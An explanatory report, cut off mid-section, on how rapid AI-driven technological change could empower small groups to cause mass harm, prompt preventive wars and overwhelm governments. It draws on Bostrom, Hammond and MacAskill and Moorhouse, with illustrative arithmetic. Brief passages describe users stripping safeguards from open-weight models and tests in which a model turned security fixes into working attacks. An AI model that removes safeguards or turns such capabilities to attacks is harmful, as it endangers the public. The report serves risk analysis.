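# Rapid technological change, empowered small groups and pre-emptive conflict: how fast transitions could destabilise states and civilisations

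## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some writers on technology and security argue that very fast technological progress would be dangerous even if every new technology worked as its makers intended. Scientists made early versions of this argument about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. More recent writers apply it mainly to artificial intelligence, because AI systems that can do scientific research might produce decades' worth of inventions in a few years. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.

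They worry about the transition from the present order to whatever follows it. During that transition, they argue, small groups could gain the means to kill very large numbers of people, states could attack rivals whose power was growing, and governments could lose control faster than anyone could build replacements for them. These claims rest on different kinds of evidence, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

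### The argument as a chain

Set out in order, the steps are these:

1. Technology advances so fast that what people can do changes greatly within a few years.
2. Some of the new capabilities are destructive, and they reach individuals and small organisations before anyone has built protections.
3. The same advances change the military balance between states, which gives the side that is losing ground a reason to fight early.
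4. The amount and novelty of change overload governments, which then struggle to enforce laws, collect taxes and keep the peace.
5. Each of these troubles makes the others worse.
6. New institutions take longer to form than old ones take to fail, so disorder comes before any new order.

A *transition* is the period in which new technology changes who can do what, from the technology's arrival until institutions have adjusted to it. Speed matters because of the *adaptation lag*, the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of a working protection or institution against it. If protections sped up as much as the technology did, the argument would be much weaker.

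In the step about access, a *small group* is an individual or an organisation of up to a few thousand people that acts without a state's resources. Whether a new tool makes such a group more dangerous depends on its *uplift*, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the next best tool. A chatbot that repeats what a library book explains gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The *offence-defence balance*, meaning the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend, also matters because a tool that helps attackers may help defenders more.

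The step about war depends on a *power shift*, a change in each side's chance of winning a war. At the extreme, one side gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. States could in principle negotiate a deal to manage a power shift, with the rising side promising restraint. The obstacle is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger.

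The case for a general breakdown depends on the claim that the troubles feed one another. If, for illustration, each of the three troubles (mass attacks by small groups, war between states, failing governments) has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and none affects the others, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The chance of all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and becomes high only if one trouble makes the next more likely. This could plausibly happen in several ways. Overloaded police miss plots. Governments racing a rival have less reason to hold back a technology that small groups could misuse. A failing state is an easy target for a stronger neighbour.

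But an attack by a small group can also strengthen the state. Samuel Hammond's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, is a main source for the argument about governments. Hammond recalls that 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and that the United States responded with tighter borders, the Patriot Act and more surveillance. He thinks the country overreacted, but the state gained more power to police its territory.

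None of these steps requires an AI system to be misaligned, meaning to pursue goals its makers did not intend. A perfectly obedient system would still help a terrorist, and a fearful government would worry about a rival having one. Hammond's third essay includes a scenario in which the largest models prove easy to control and American institutions break down anyway. His later *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2025) calls state collapse or regime change likely "even under best case scenarios". Loss of control over AI is a separate danger, with its own arguments and evidence, and is not part of the chain above.

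### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

Writers on AI often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably, but scholars of war distinguish them. In *Preventive War*, Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, separates them by motive and timing. A state fights a *preventive war* because it expects a rival to become stronger later, though the rival is not about to attack. It launches a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes that the rival is about to strike and that striking first would give it an advantage. In Levy's account, leaders who pre-empt do not want war but feel they have no choice, whereas leaders who act preventively want a war now to avoid a worse one later.

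Israel's history has an example of each. In June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's military aircraft on the ground. Israeli leaders said they were responding to a threat that was days away at most. Historians still dispute how close an Egyptian attack was, but the reasoning was pre-emptive. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, and Israel wanted to stop it from getting one, so Levy lists the raid as a preventive strike.

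A state that fears a surprise attack has less reason to shoot first if its forces can survive one. Survivable forces do less to reassure a state that fears permanent decline, which needs some confidence about how its rival will behave in ten years. The warning signs also differ, because a preventive attack can come long before the rival has a weapon to use.

Much of what people call pre-emption in the AI debate is prevention by this standard. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" and so bring a "significant first-mover advantage" (The Washington Times, 2025). A government that bombed a rival's computing centres before such a weapon existed would be acting preventively, whereas pre-emption would mean striking because it believed the finished weapon was about to be used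 against it.

Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy, because he can think of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. He uses "preventive war" only as shorthand for a war in which that motive was the main cause.

### State failure, partial collapse and extinction

People who warn of "collapse" can mean very different amounts of damage. *State failure* is a government's loss of control over organised violence, basic services or taxation in much of its territory, as in Somalia after 1991. It is terrible for the people who live through it, but the rest of the world can carry on. *Partial collapse* is a large, lasting loss of population, output or political order in a region or worldwide, short of extinction. *Extinction* means that no humans survive. Evidence that fast change can break a state is therefore not evidence that it can bring down a civilisation.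 Hammond foresees failed states but does not define the term.

Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the most precise threshold for damage at the level of a whole civilisation. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, counts as "civilisational devastation" any destructive event at least as bad as either of these:

- the death of 15 per cent of the world's population
- a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade

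About 1.2 billion people would have to die to reach 15 per cent of today's population of a little over eight billion. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the people then living. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so even the complete loss of its economy would not reach the output threshold without heavy damage elsewhere.

Bostrom set the threshold at harm grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic measures that preventing it might require, such as constant surveillance or a world government. He did not need to set it as high as extinction. The threshold is less useful for measuring the disorder that worries Hammond, because several large countries could collapse without meeting it.

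Bostrom also treats vulnerabilities as opening and closing. One opens when a dangerous capability arrives, and closes when people can afford to protect themselves or can no longer produce the dangerous thing. This report uses *stabilisation* to mean a change in institutions or technology that closes a vulnerability, whether before or after it has done its damage. Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, calling the world stabilised only if the change prevents the catastrophe. The wider sense is needed to discuss whether disorder comes before stabilisation, because a peace settlement signed after decades of war also closes a vulnerability.

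### From the atomic bomb to AI

The full chain combines claims from different people, most of whom did not hold the rest of it. The part about war between states appeared early, in the *Franck Report* (1945), a memorandum that scientists on the American atomic project sent to the Secretary of War in June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima. They warned that a larger stockpile would not keep the United States safe, because a rival afraid of being "outnumbered and outgunned" might launch a sudden attack. Their reasoning combined the two motives that Levy separates: a fear of inferiority, and the great advantage that nuclear weapons would give to whoever struck first. They expected other nations to overcome the American head start in three or four years and to draw even in eight to ten. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, about when the scientists had expected. The sudden attack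 did not come, and the United States, as Levy points out, did not use force to stop either the Soviet or the Chinese bomb.

An early fear of hidden attack appeared in *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Compton, Bohr and colleagues (1946) that sold a hundred thousand copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2007). In a chapter called "The new technique of private war", the physicist Edward Condon imagined saboteurs planting atomic bombs in American buildings ahead of a war. As Time's *World War III Preview* summarised him, he thought that only a police state tighter than any in history could guard against them. Condon presented the technique as attractive to an aggressor nation, although his title suggests private actors. The idea that a handful of people might do such a thing for their own reasons became prominent later.

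*Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote while a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, centres on the speed of technological change. He argued that industrial societies had absorbed earlier advances by spreading them over more territory and into larger political units, but that this outlet was closing because the Earth is finite. He feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could now decide a war before anyone had time to devise countermeasures, which is a military form of the adaptation lag. He did not see banning dangerous inventions as a remedy, because useful and harmful techniques are so closely related, and he thought the most useful ones could also be the most destabilising. He believed new "political forms and procedures" would be necessary. His most hopeful answer was that humanity had survived similar tests before, "after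 varying amounts of trouble". The essay connects rapid change to war and outgrown institutions, but does not discuss small groups.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) focuses on empowered small groups. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to remove those barriers, so that knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In his view, self-replication increased the danger because an engineered organism can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

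Bostrom's 2019 paper turned this fear into a general hypothesis. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing, global governance, or both. He does not claim that this is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He treats mass destruction by small groups and weapons that reward a first strike as separate vulnerabilities, either of which could be ruinous alone. The hypothesis concerns the *level* of technology, not its rate of change, because a civilisation that developed slowly would still reach the same dangerous inventions eventually. Speed matters only to whether the protections will be ready in time.

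Writers concerned with AI have since applied the argument about interstate war to an "AI takeoff", a period in which automated research makes technology advance much faster. A state that fell behind might conclude that the leader would soon be safe from retaliation, and start a nuclear war before that happened. Leaders on every side would also barely understand the weapons and intentions they were judging, so war could begin by mistake even if peace was in everyone's interest. This argument is about states and does not depend on terrorists or failing governments.

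Hammond comes closest to the whole chain. He argues that technology is changing faster than institutions can follow, that powerful AI will spread widely, and that slow governments will fragment or shrink to a few functions. His precedents are the printing press and, in his second essay, the decades of European war before the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he said he expected a similar transition after AGI, but one "much more compressed in time". He also forecasts war, but in his version strong states use AI to conquer neighbours that have already failed, whereas in Levy's a declining power attacks a rising one. He adds that the order of events matters, because institutions that break early will be missing when more dangerous AI arrives.

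Hammond thinks anarchy is only one possible result. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), a later academic version of his argument, describes two ways a free society could fail. The state could use AGI to watch and control everyone, or it could lose its legitimacy to private actors whom AGI has made powerful. The usual version of the argument leaves out the first possibility.

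Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, covers nearly all the same dangers but does not link them in sequence. His five problems are wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, non-experts able to develop weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with their own agency, and instability. According to the summary in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stresses that progress on one problem may undermine progress on another. For instance, a government that races to be first with a wonder weapon may alarm the rival it hopes to deter.

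## Why speed matters: change that outruns adaptation

Whether protections are ready in time depends on how often dangerous capabilities arrive and how long people need to respond to each one. A country's slow institutions could cope with one new threat a generation, but they would fall behind if threats came every few months, even if no single threat was worse than before.

### The arithmetic of open threats

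Suppose that each threat stays open for the whole of its adaptation lag, the years that people need to respond to it. On average, then:

open threats = arrivals per year × years needed to respond

Engineers apply the same rule, Little's law, to queues. The numbers below are invented and start with one new threat every five years and a response that takes ten years.

| Case | Arrivals per year | Years to respond | Threats open at once |
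|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Technology ten times faster, responses unchanged | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Technology ten times faster, responses three times faster | 2 | 3.3 | about 7 |
| Both ten times faster | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The danger therefore comes from threats speeding up more than the defences against them. If everything sped up tenfold, people would in one respect be safer, because they would face each threat unprotected for one year instead of ten.

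During a burst of progress, the number of open threats would rise gradually. If it started at two and responses still took ten years, it would reach about 11 after five years and 20 after ten. A burst that ended early would do much less harm.

The formula also assumes that work on one threat does not delay work on another. In practice, agencies share staff, money and political attention. If a government completed only one response every five years while two threats arrived each year, its backlog would grow by about 1.8 threats a year during the burst. Threats also differ in severity, and one that could kill millions may matter more than the other 19 together.

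### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as would take a hundred years at the past century's rate. They expect the resulting inventions to include new weapons, but do not estimate how many of the inventions would be dangerous.

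One thought experiment illustrates such rapid change by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. In this version, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

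MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technological change would speed up but people would not. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If every process in history ran ten times faster, including human thought, the same events would simply happen sooner.

Their case that this could actually happen rests on growth rates estimated in early 2025:

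- The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three. Together these made training more than ten times as effective each year.
- The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5 times.
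- Multiplying the gain in running efficiency by the growth in computing power gives a population of AI "researchers" that could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because the first rises by 2,400 per cent a year and the second by 4 per cent. The ratio is about 80 if growth is measured in doublings per year, which is still very large. This growth has little effect on research while AI's share of the work is small. It becomes decisive at parity, when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

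More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, so the next step uses a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so a tenfold rise in research effort at first makes progress only about 5.6 times faster. Dividing by a power of *A* accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. With these values, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year produces technological growth of 1.25 per cent a year. To make technology grow ten times faster for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40 per cent a year, a total increase of roughly 600-fold.

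In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after parity, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not start a self-sustaining cycle of self-improvement. Under the model, that much effort would still produce more than 300 years of progress.

This result depends heavily on how quickly the returns to extra effort diminish. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic assumption, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. The same ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They concede that under this assumption the case "no longer seems clear".

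### Why institutions might not keep up

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect responses to lag. People would still think at their present speed. Many institutions follow fixed schedules, and societies learn by trial and error over whole lifetimes. They cite American regulators, who held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

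Covid also showed how much a response can speed up under pressure. The first vaccines reached the public within about a year of the outbreak, whereas vaccine development usually took many years. AI could speed up responses further by designing drugs, drafting rules or checking whether states were keeping to a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help a great deal, but expect some threats to arrive before advisers good enough to deal with them. Officials would have to decide whether to trust the advice, and rivals would still have to agree on terms.

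These are good reasons to expect responses to speed up less than technology. The argument depends mainly on how much less, because responding even three times as fast would cut the number of open threats in the example from 20 to about seven.

### Physical limits and diminishing returns

Research also needs laboratories, materials and experiments that cannot simply be sped up. Designing a drug by computer does not make its human trial run a hundred times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that physical limits would raise the necessary growth in AI research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. That is still far below the ten-million-fold growth in their conservative scenario. They also expect AI to get more out of each experiment, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

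Another of their replies is that the overall rate of progress is an average. The world could make a century of progress in a decade even without advances in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced far enough. This supports their main claim more than the argument about danger, because a hundred years of progress in mathematics need not bring a hundred years of new weapons. The danger depends on how fast dangerous technologies and the protections against them advance. Many protections have to be tested, manufactured and installed, so they could fall behind threats that someone can create on a computer, but weapons that need factories would face similar delays.

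The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more basic criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). He argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Improvements become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the prospect of such an explosion seriously, but they list his paper among what are perhaps the strongest arguments against it.

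MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-accelerating software cycle at roughly even, and their conservative scenario doesn't assume one. If Thorstad is right, his criticism rules out the fastest scenarios. A slower burst could still happen, but only if AI matches human researchers by other means and its extra effort keeps producing results.

### The slow-adoption objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that new capabilities would change the world so quickly even if they arrived. They argue that inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own timescale. Language models are an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Adoption comes later, as people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that adoption in safety-critical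 fields trails technical capability by decades, because organisations and regulators limit its speed. They also consider benchmarks a poor guide to economic effects.

They compare AI with electricity, which transformed economies over decades. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, they write that viewing AI as normal "is not to understate its impact". They expect large effects to arrive slowly enough for existing institutions to keep control, according to a course summary from Aalborg University. In terms of the arithmetic above, they predict far fewer arrivals per year.

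Sceptics also raise this objection about military technology. According to Rendall and colleagues, they point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they affect anything. If so, a laboratory breakthrough would shift power between states more slowly than the breakthrough itself suggests, which matters for the argument about war.

However, the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply mainly to careful users. A hospital must test software, train its staff and satisfy regulators, whereas a criminal does not have to. Criminals still need skill, money and sometimes materials, so they cannot necessarily use every new capability at once. But slow adoption by most organisations could still delay protections more than it delays threats.

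### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI capability has kept rising quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. The score rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 12 a year between the last two. The index measures test performance, so it cannot show that technology as a whole is advancing faster.

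METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. MacAskill and Moorhouse used its estimate that this length was doubling about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Physical inputs to AI are growing fast too, and the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to the June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

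None of this shows that AI can do research on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in early 2025 that the best systems matched experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, within time limits of up to about four hours. They conceded that even hard tests like this one use self-contained, well-defined tasks with quick feedback. Researchers also have to choose between directions, work with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

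Some of the figures MacAskill and Moorhouse cite come from the AI laboratories themselves. OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 72 per cent of the problems in a test of real software work. Anthropic informally estimated that refinements made after a model's main training add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave that estimate out of their 25-fold growth figure. Including it would raise the figure to 75-fold.

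Epoch AI's new test based on a complex board game suggests that AI struggles to learn from experience (*The Epoch Brief*, July 2026). A result from one game is not conclusive, but it bears directly on whether AI could replace researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on that. AI capability is advancing at least as fast as they assumed, but it remains unproven that capable AI can do research independently.

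### How long a capability stays out of general reach

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few "closed" models, which people can use only through the developer. It becomes much harder to control once it reaches an "open-weight" model, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run privately. Users can then remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. The delay between the capability's appearance in closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare.

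Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a separate estimate for attacks on computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones for experts. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a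 longer simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

AISI treats its result from the longer simulation as weaker evidence because the institute had fewer simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The institute also cautions that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A preliminary test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks.

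Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses a different set of tests, puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The methods differ, so this does not show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to assume that it will keep shrinking. The better-supported conclusion is that defenders have only months to adapt.

How much they can do in those months depends on how quickly they work. Suppose a company needs nine months to protect its systems and starts on the day a closed model first shows a dangerous capability. If open-weight models are five months behind, the company is exposed for four months. If it needs only three months, it is protected in time. The company could be exposed sooner if attackers steal a closed model or misuse one despite its safeguards.

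In cybersecurity, defenders can use the strongest closed models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. The July edition of Epoch AI's newsletter reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos arrived, which suggests that this is already happening. But disclosing a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they install a fix. In tests Epoch AI reported in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Finding vulnerabilities faster may therefore do little good unless companies also deliver fixes faster.

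Other protections take longer than a software update. Against engineered diseases, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment, systems to track new pathogens and a form of ultraviolet light to disinfect indoor spaces. These need factories, money and installation in many buildings, so a government that waited for a dangerous capability to appear would have little chance of finishing within five months.

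## Small groups with the power to cause mass harm: the argument

A gap of a few months between a capability and protection against it is dangerous only if somebody exploits the gap. Bostrom uses an imagined history of the atomic bomb to argue that somebody would.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes that glass, metal and a battery had been enough, and asks what Szilard and his government could have done.

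1. Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he says nothing, they find it themselves, and eventually any inventive science student could.
2. The government bans nuclear research. It has to close physics departments without giving the reason. Dismissed researchers guess it and some of them talk, while scientists abroad make the same discovery.
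3. The government tries to remove the materials. Society cannot do without metal. Officials can ban glass and seize batteries, but people hide some, and broken glass lies everywhere.
4. Attacks begin. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what happens to destroy many cities.

In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass. The police enforce the ban with paid informants, frequent raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb. Survivors would still remember the method, so the danger would return once they relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

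The story makes a good case that secrecy, research bans and control of materials would all fail against a weapon this simple, but it gives no evidence that such a weapon is possible. Controls on real nuclear weapons have worked partly because the materials are hard to make, a difficulty Bostrom attributes to luck.

### Type-1 vulnerabilities and the semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom calls this kind of danger a *type-1 vulnerability*. It exists if a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the present world order, the few people who want mass destruction would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation.

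The easier an attack is, the less destructive each one needs to be to devastate civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, so this might not be enough. If the same five people could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects devastation within a few years. With weapons that destroy one city each, devastation would take hundreds of attackers, but they would not have to coordinate.

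The "present world order" in the definition is what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. It has three features:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Murders happen even in well-run countries.
- **Weak global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
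- **Diverse motives.** Most people want ordinary things such as money, status and comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Weak global governance matters here mainly because, if one country fails to police its population, a pandemic could start there and kill people everywhere.

The argument about small groups then has four premises:

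1. Technology lowers the skill and money needed to cause mass harm.
2. Some of the people who gain the ability want to use it.
3. Police cannot stop all of them.
4. Defences do not improve enough to make up for the larger number of attackers.

### Expected attacks per year

A simple formula connects the premises:

expected attacks per year = people able × share willing each year × chance of success

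The numbers in this example are invented. If 10,000 people are able to carry out an attack, one in a million of them is willing to in any given year, and half of the attempts succeed, there will be an average of 0.005 successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. If a new tool gives 100 million people that ability, the average rises to 50 a year, or about one a week, even though people are no more violent than before.

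Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people today. He is counting people who might ever act, whereas the formula uses the share who act in a given year. If each member of the residual acted about once a decade, 100 million able people would produce five successful attacks a year.

The formula also leaves out severity. If each attack killed a million people, 50 attacks a year would take 24 years to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, and governments would have time to respond. If each killed 100 million, 12 attacks would be enough.

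### How far ability would spread

People have predicted for more than 20 years that amateurs would soon be able to do dangerous biology. The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and a 2008 article about people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. It also lists as a "myth" the fear that amateur biologists would supply terrorists with knowledge and equipment. Those early warnings are a reason to be cautious about new ones, though AI could help with tasks that cheaper equipment did not make easier. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, it is hard to identify the barriers to biological attacks and harder still to know whether AI is lowering them.

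The ability to cause mass harm could also spread suddenly after years of little change. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the larger biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or the few with great resources. They treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The table shows why the number of steps matters. It assumes that a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of success at every step, that ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and that every actor tries once.

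| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |

Almost all the danger comes from the strong actors when there are ten steps, but from the weak ones when there are three. Sandberg and Nelson's model shows the same pattern with a continuous range of actors instead of two types. According to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, the likely perpetrator of an attack is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

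The result holds only if no single step is much harder than the rest. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged such a step might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. In the three-step case above, if weak actors' chance of success at one step were one in ten million instead of one in ten, their expected successes would fall from 1,000 to 0.001. A tool that makes the easy steps easier would then add little danger, because people would still fail at the hard one.

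While the chain stays long, states and well-funded organisations deserve more attention than they get. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson. They say that people working on AI and biological risk focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

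### Whether the people who are able would be willing

The formula holds only if people who have the ability are as likely to be willing as everyone else. They may be much less likely. Someone who has spent ten years becoming a virologist probably has patience, colleagues and a career to lose, and many would-be mass killers have none of these. If the 10,000 able people are a tenth as likely to be willing as other people, the expected number of attacks falls from 0.005 a year to 0.0005, or one every 2,000 years.

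This filter protects people only while the ability takes years to acquire. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will remove the filter. In an essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, he writes that AI will raise the "disturbed loner" who lacks discipline or skill to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. If the 100 million newly able people have not passed through the filter, one in a million of them may be willing, and the expected number rises from 0.0005 to 50. That is a 100,000-fold increase, compared with 10,000-fold if willingness and ability had been unrelated from the start. The negative correlation between the two therefore makes the present safer than the simple formula implies, but it also makes the change more abrupt if a tool removes that correlation.

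Part of the filter could survive, because a person too disorganised to finish a degree may also be too disorganised to finish a long and dangerous project with an AI tutor. If only 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed instead of 50 per cent, 100 million able people would produce one successful attack every two years. But the filter may be weaker for organised groups than for loners. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated.

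The rarity of past attacks does not settle how many people are willing. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits and claims that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. The alternative is that hardly anyone wants to. Either explanation can fit the same record:

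- If 100 people are able and one in 10,000 is willing each year, a 50 per cent success rate gives 0.005 attacks a year.
- If a million people are able and one in 100 million is willing, the result is also 0.005.

If 100 million people become able to carry out an attack, the first explanation predicts 5,000 attacks a year and the second predicts one every two years. A forecast therefore needs separate evidence about motive, such as how many people have tried and failed.

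Willingness could also change. Bostrom expects one nuclear attack to give other people the idea. He doubts that governments could solve the problem by making people less violent, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving the residual would halve the expected number of attacks, but enough attackers might remain to devastate civilisation. Nobody knows whether that would take one attacker or many thousands. If the necessary number is equally likely to lie in any of three to six successive tenfold ranges, halving the residual covers less than a third of one range on a logarithmic scale, which gives roughly his figure.

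### What the police would have to achieve

If 50 attacks a year would succeed without police intervention, police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still let one through every two years. To reduce that to one a century, they would have to stop 99.98 per cent. If only 0.005 attacks a year would otherwise succeed, stopping 99 per cent would leave one every 20,000 years. The premise that police cannot stop enough attacks is therefore strong only once many people are able to carry them out.

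Punishment would not deter everyone, because some attackers do not mind being caught or killed. Police would have to stop them beforehand. Bostrom says the chances of doing so would depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from lawful activity. Buying glass and batteries, for example, would look like ordinary shopping.

At first, only specialists in one type of laboratory might be able to use a dangerous technique. Screening a few thousand employees could then reduce the risk considerably for several years, but only if someone recognises the danger before the technique becomes easy.

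### Whether defence would keep up

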